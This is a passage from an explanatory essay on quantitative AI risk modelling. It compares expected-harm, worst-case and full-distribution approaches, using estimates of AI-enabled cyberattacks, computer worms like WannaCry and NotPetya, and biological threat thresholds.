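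In their own sample limit, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They also cite a similar American aviation rule, which allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Both rules fix a severity and limit its likelihood. Expected harm is instead an average over all outcomes, so a lower chance of one kind of harm can offset a higher chance of another.

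Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to make the estimate in six steps:

1. Choose a representative set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
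3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurements, such as test scores, that indicate how much an AI system could change them.
5. Ask experts to translate those measurements into new values for the four quantities.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts consider plausible and calculates the harm each time.

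The last step helps avoid compounding conservatism. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, so the simulation rarely combines several extreme values unless the quantities tend to rise together. It also produces a full range of possible totals as well as an average, so an assessor can say, for example, that there is a 10 percent chance that damage will exceed a certain amount in a year. Murray and colleagues value such claims because evidence can count against them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, its makers know to review it.

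Few people understand both AI and a particular kind of attack well enough to supply the numbers. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. The researchers experimented with language models to produce estimates on a larger scale, and one expert checked the results for implausible values.

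The method is still immature. Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what good practice involves (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use a simplified version of this method. For each pathway j, meaning one kind of attacker using one kind of attack, they calculate

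E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm per success. They do this once with AI and once without it, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences over all pathways. With a baseline of zero, the formula gives the familiar yearly totals for the hypothetical capabilities: 1,000 × 0.1 × 109.9 = 10,990 units for A and 1,000 × 0.6 × 30 = 18,000 for B.

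Their baseline for harm from real cyberattacks is an estimated $500 billion a year worldwide, based on British and American surveys of victims, scaled up to the whole world, and on figures for spending on defence against attacks. They divided this total among ten pathways and estimated how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would increase attacks and their chance of success. If the public could use such a model through an ordinary online service, the added harm would be about $68 billion a year. The least skilled attackers account for 73 percent of this, mostly through phishing and other routine crime.

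The $68 billion figure is illustrative. Anterola and colleagues set the inputs themselves, including the effect of AI on each pathway, and chose the baseline values to add up to $500 billion. Their results are proportional to that baseline, so the ends of the baseline's 90 percent interval, $100 billion and $1 trillion, would give about $14 billion and $136 billion. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the extra harm from the least skilled attackers, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

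They compare these totals with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, but acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable and use the legal figure only as a rough guide to scale. The law applies that figure to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of attacks, most of them small. An extra $68 billion a year therefore doesn't show that any one attack would be a catastrophe under the law.

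They don't use the dollar estimate to set their proposed threshold either. They recommend stronger safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, which no model had done before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Expected harm helps explain why this ability matters, but they say their recommendation would stand even if the harm figures changed.

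### When the worst attacks get worse

In the cyber estimate, AI increases the number of attacks and, for some attackers, the chance of success, but the average harm per successful attack stays the same. The worst attacks can therefore become more common, along with all the others, but they can't become more destructive or make up a larger share of the total.

Suppose attackers already achieved all of capability A's results without AI. A new AI system leaves their number of attempts and success rate unchanged, but raises the worst result from 10,000 units to 100,000. Expected harm per attempt then rises from 10.99 to 100.99 units. An assessor who kept harm per success at its old value of 109.9 would conclude that the AI system had added no harm.

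The formula allows harm per success to change, and Anterola and colleagues suggest testing what happens when it does. They kept it fixed because most of the available evidence concerned what AI systems could do and how often they succeeded. The record of terrorism gives some support for this assumption, because the mix of small and large attacks changed little over 40 years. But assuming that harm per success is fixed leaves out one of the main reasons for worrying about worst cases, which is that a new tool might allow a larger attack than any before.

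### No number for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological weapons, with casualties as the unit of harm, and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. In cybersecurity, researchers can check all three quantities against records of real attacks. In biology, there have been effectively no sophisticated attempts in modern times, nobody has observed a complete success, and casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but they have no record to test them against.

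Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, however. If the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack were 11 percent, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of going 25 years without one. For an attack that would kill a million people, 25 years without one is therefore consistent with anything from almost no expected deaths to about 110,000 a year.

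Anterola and colleagues describe what a biological threshold could look like once better evidence exists. Developers would simulate how much AI raised an attacker's chance of success, and strengthen their safeguards if the increase at the 90th percentile of the simulations exceeded a set amount, such as a doubling. A 10 percent chance of a doubling would be enough to require stronger safeguards. This threshold is closer to a reasonable worst case than to an average, although it concerns the chance of success rather than the number of deaths.

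Expected harm therefore works best for frequent crimes, which leave records, and worst for the unprecedented attacks that dominate the developers' frameworks. Large cyberattacks fall in between, because a few have happened.

### What two computer worms cost

Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine one such threat for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The paper covers only worms that destroy or lock up data, and only the economic damage they cause.

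The two main precedents are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, but even these figures are uncertain. They found only one academic study of NotPetya's cost that explained its methods. It counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion among firms further down their supply chains. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's statement about his country's losses, gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion.

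Both attacks could have been much worse. A researcher found a way to halt most of WannaCry's damage after about seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of estimating what a worst-case version would have cost in 2017:

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| Let WannaCry spread for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| Apply Ukraine's proportional loss from NotPetya to the world economy | $408 billion |
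| Count only the cost of replacing destroyed computers | $25 billion |
| Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion |

They settled on around $100 billion. They discounted the highest estimates because defenders would have had time to respond, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. These reasons are sensible, but the choice depends heavily on judgement. The highest estimate in the table is more than 600 times the lowest, so two careful assessors could reach very different maximum credible harms for the same worm.

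Security has improved since 2017, and Halstead and Righetti suggest a range of $10 billion to roughly $150 billion in damage for an attack today. But one of their calculations assumes $1 billion to $150 billion and another assumes $10 billion to $100 billion, and their estimates of expected harm depend directly on the range.

### How much AI would add

To estimate the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti imagined a test in which access to a leading model allowed a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop the kind of powerful tool that such a worm needs, given three months of full-time work. They also assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

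They divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that its members could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the yearly chance of at least one attack is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). They multiplied this chance by the damage to get the expected harm. For example, a 20 percent chance of a $10 billion attack gives an expected harm of $2 billion a year. The calculation covers only the first major attack, because that attack might frighten companies into improving their security or inspire others to copy it.

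The Forecasting Research Institute helped the authors run a small pilot survey. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts, and the second, which ended in January 2026, had 13 superforecasters and 4 experts. Participants read a 16-page version of the report without the authors' estimates. They provided probabilities for the model, for which the authors supplied the damage figures, and also forecast the overall danger directly. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts. Participants had no chance to discuss their answers with one another.

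In the model, the new AI capability added about $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack. The direct forecasts for 2026 were higher:

| Median forecast | Without further AI progress | With the AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, experts | About 12 percent | 41 percent |
| The same, superforecasters | 5 percent | 15 percent |
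| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline forecasts of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. Only two such worms have caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, an average of less than $1 billion in damage a year.

Very small probabilities probably explain much of the gap. Participants estimated the probability that a year's total damage would fall within each of several bands. The median superforecaster gave a 35 percent chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.1 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The first band adds at most $350 million to expected damage, while the second adds between $1 billion and $10 billion despite being 350 times less likely. The second band also conflicts with Halstead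 and Righetti's own upper limit, since it would take about seven attacks of $150 billion each to reach $1 trillion in a year.

The survey is also becoming outdated. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates now looked conservative, and Astra's later test results support their view. But OpenAI released Astra with safeguards, and most survey participants thought safeguards would reduce the risk.

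### One threat, several grades

The same worm can receive a different grade for each reference outcome:

| Reference outcome | Grade for data-damaging worms |
|---|---|
| Maximum credible harm | $100 billion to $150 billion for one attack |
| Reasonable worst case, ignoring years rarer than 1 in 10 | At least $10 billion a year |
| Reasonable worst case, ignoring years rarer than 1 in 1,000 | About $1 trillion a year or more |
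| Most likely harm, successful attacks | Unclear; the two main cases cost $1 billion and $10 billion |
| Typical outcome, one year | Less than $10 billion |
| Expected added harm, from the model | $1 billion to $10 billion a year |
| Expected added harm, from direct forecasts | $23 billion to $52 billion a year |

The reasonable worst cases, which come from the superforecasters' answers, show how much the cut-off matters. A planner who adopts the trillion-dollar figure is relying on a one-in-1,000 probability that the study itself doesn't accept.

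The best argument for using expected harm is that it captures changes in the chance of a very damaging attack, which neither the maximum nor the typical outcome shows clearly. Both groups thought AI would at least triple the chance of a $10 billion attack. Yet the maximum stays about the same if thousands of other people gain the ability to carry out such attacks, because the $100 billion estimate describes what states could have done in 2017 without AI. The typical year also stays below $10 billion, because even the median expert gave a 59 percent chance that no worm would cause that much damage.

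AI could also raise the damage from each attack. Halstead and Righetti suggest that it might help attackers avoid the kind of mistake that limited WannaCry, and might help people who, unlike NotPetya's makers, want to cause as much destruction as they can. An estimate that kept harm per successful attack fixed would miss both effects.

### One attempt in a thousand

The main weakness of expected harm, as the trillion-dollar band suggests, is that it can depend on a probability too small to measure. Suppose a closer look at capability A shows that, out of 1,000 attempts, the number causing 10,000 units of harm is 2 rather than 1, and the number causing 100 units is 8 rather than 9. The yearly total becomes 90 × 1 + 8 × 100 + 2 × 10,000 = 20,890 units. Expected harm per attempt rises from 10.99 to 20.89 and overtakes B's 18.

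Changing only one attempt in 1,000 has reversed the ranking of the two capabilities. A's maximum is still 10,000, its typical outcome is still 0, and its most likely harm among successes is still 1. Its reasonable worst case, with the cut at 1 attempt in 200, is still 100.

The ranking of A and B depends on whether A's worst result occurs more or less often than about 1.7 times per 1,000 attempts. An assessor who saw it once in 1,000 attempts could not tell whether the true rate was above or below that threshold. If A's other results varied as little as possible, the 95 percent confidence interval for its expected harm would run from about 1.3 to 56 units per attempt. For B, 600 successes in 1,000 attempts would give an interval from about 17.1 to 18.9. An assessor would need roughly 9,000 attempts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that A's worst result occurred twice per 1,000 attempts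 rather than once.

Heavy-tailed records have the same problem even when they are long. Clauset and colleagues fitted a curve with an exponent of about 2.4 to deadly terrorist attacks. If the exponent were 2.2, the average would rise from 3.5 to 6 times the smallest attack the curve covers, while the median would hardly change. At an exponent of 2 or below, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of the largest attack. The assessor then has to estimate that limit, which again requires judging the maximum credible harm.

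This sensitivity also leaves room for convenient estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A developer that wanted to keep A below a limit of 15 units could judge that the worst result occurs once in 1,000 attempts instead of twice, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. Independent reviewers might catch a careless estimate, but they would also lack the observations needed to establish the true rate.

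Halstead and Righetti defend numerical estimates despite these problems because the usual alternative, intuition, is also subject to bias and makes it harder to see why people disagree. Their survey partly supports this. The groups broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level criminals were, so researchers know which questions to study next. Halstead and Righetti prefer simple models, because extra quantities give researchers more choices that outsiders can't easily check.

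But a simple model can leave out connections between its parts. For example, an attacker's skill might raise the chance of success at every stage, or passwords stolen in one crime might make another possible. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others, as one way to include these connections. The networks need many more estimates from experts, who often find it hard to give reliable ones, so the added detail may shift uncertainty into those estimates without reducing it.

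### Reporting the whole distribution

An assessor can report how likely each level of harm is instead of combining the levels into one number. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* spread their probabilities over all five levels of its severity scale, so they didn't have to choose between the worst outcome and the most likely one. The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer the same questions more than once and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

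The same approach gives the following results for capabilities A and B:

| Harm from one attempt | A | A with the revised estimate | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| 1 to 9 units | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| 10 to 99 units | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 to 999 units | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 1,000 units or more | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

A reader can see that B is a frequent, moderate danger and A is a rare, severe one. The two versions of A are nearly identical, and the only dispute is how often the largest attacks occur. Someone who knew only that A's expected harm had risen from 10.99 to 20.89 might think the whole danger had doubled.

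A single average also doesn't show how large an event people need to prepare for. B's 600 attacks cause 18,000 units of harm a year. One attack of 18 million units every thousand years would have the same yearly average, but a hospital that could treat the victims of the first might be useless in the second. Farmer's curve gave large accidents extra weight because of their size, whereas expected harm treats these two dangers as equal. With the full distribution, a government that considers one enormous disaster worse than many small ones can apply that judgement itself, and a regulator can read off the chance of exceeding its legal limit.

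The bands need numbers as well as names. If the top band is "catastrophic" or "1,000 units or more", a reader can't tell whether A's worst result is 1,000 units or 10,000. That difference alone changes A's expected harm from 1.99 to 10.99 per attempt. Halstead and Righetti's survey used dollar bands up to $10 trillion, so readers could see how much the top band mattered.

A distribution doesn't make the small probabilities any more reliable, and they can change greatly depending on how researchers combine experts' answers. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01 percent and a tenth puts it at 10 percent. The median is 0.01 percent and the mean is about 1 percent, 100 times as high. The tenth expert may have noticed something important or may be wrong. If the researchers publish the individual answers, readers can at least see that almost all of the estimated risk comes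 from one person.
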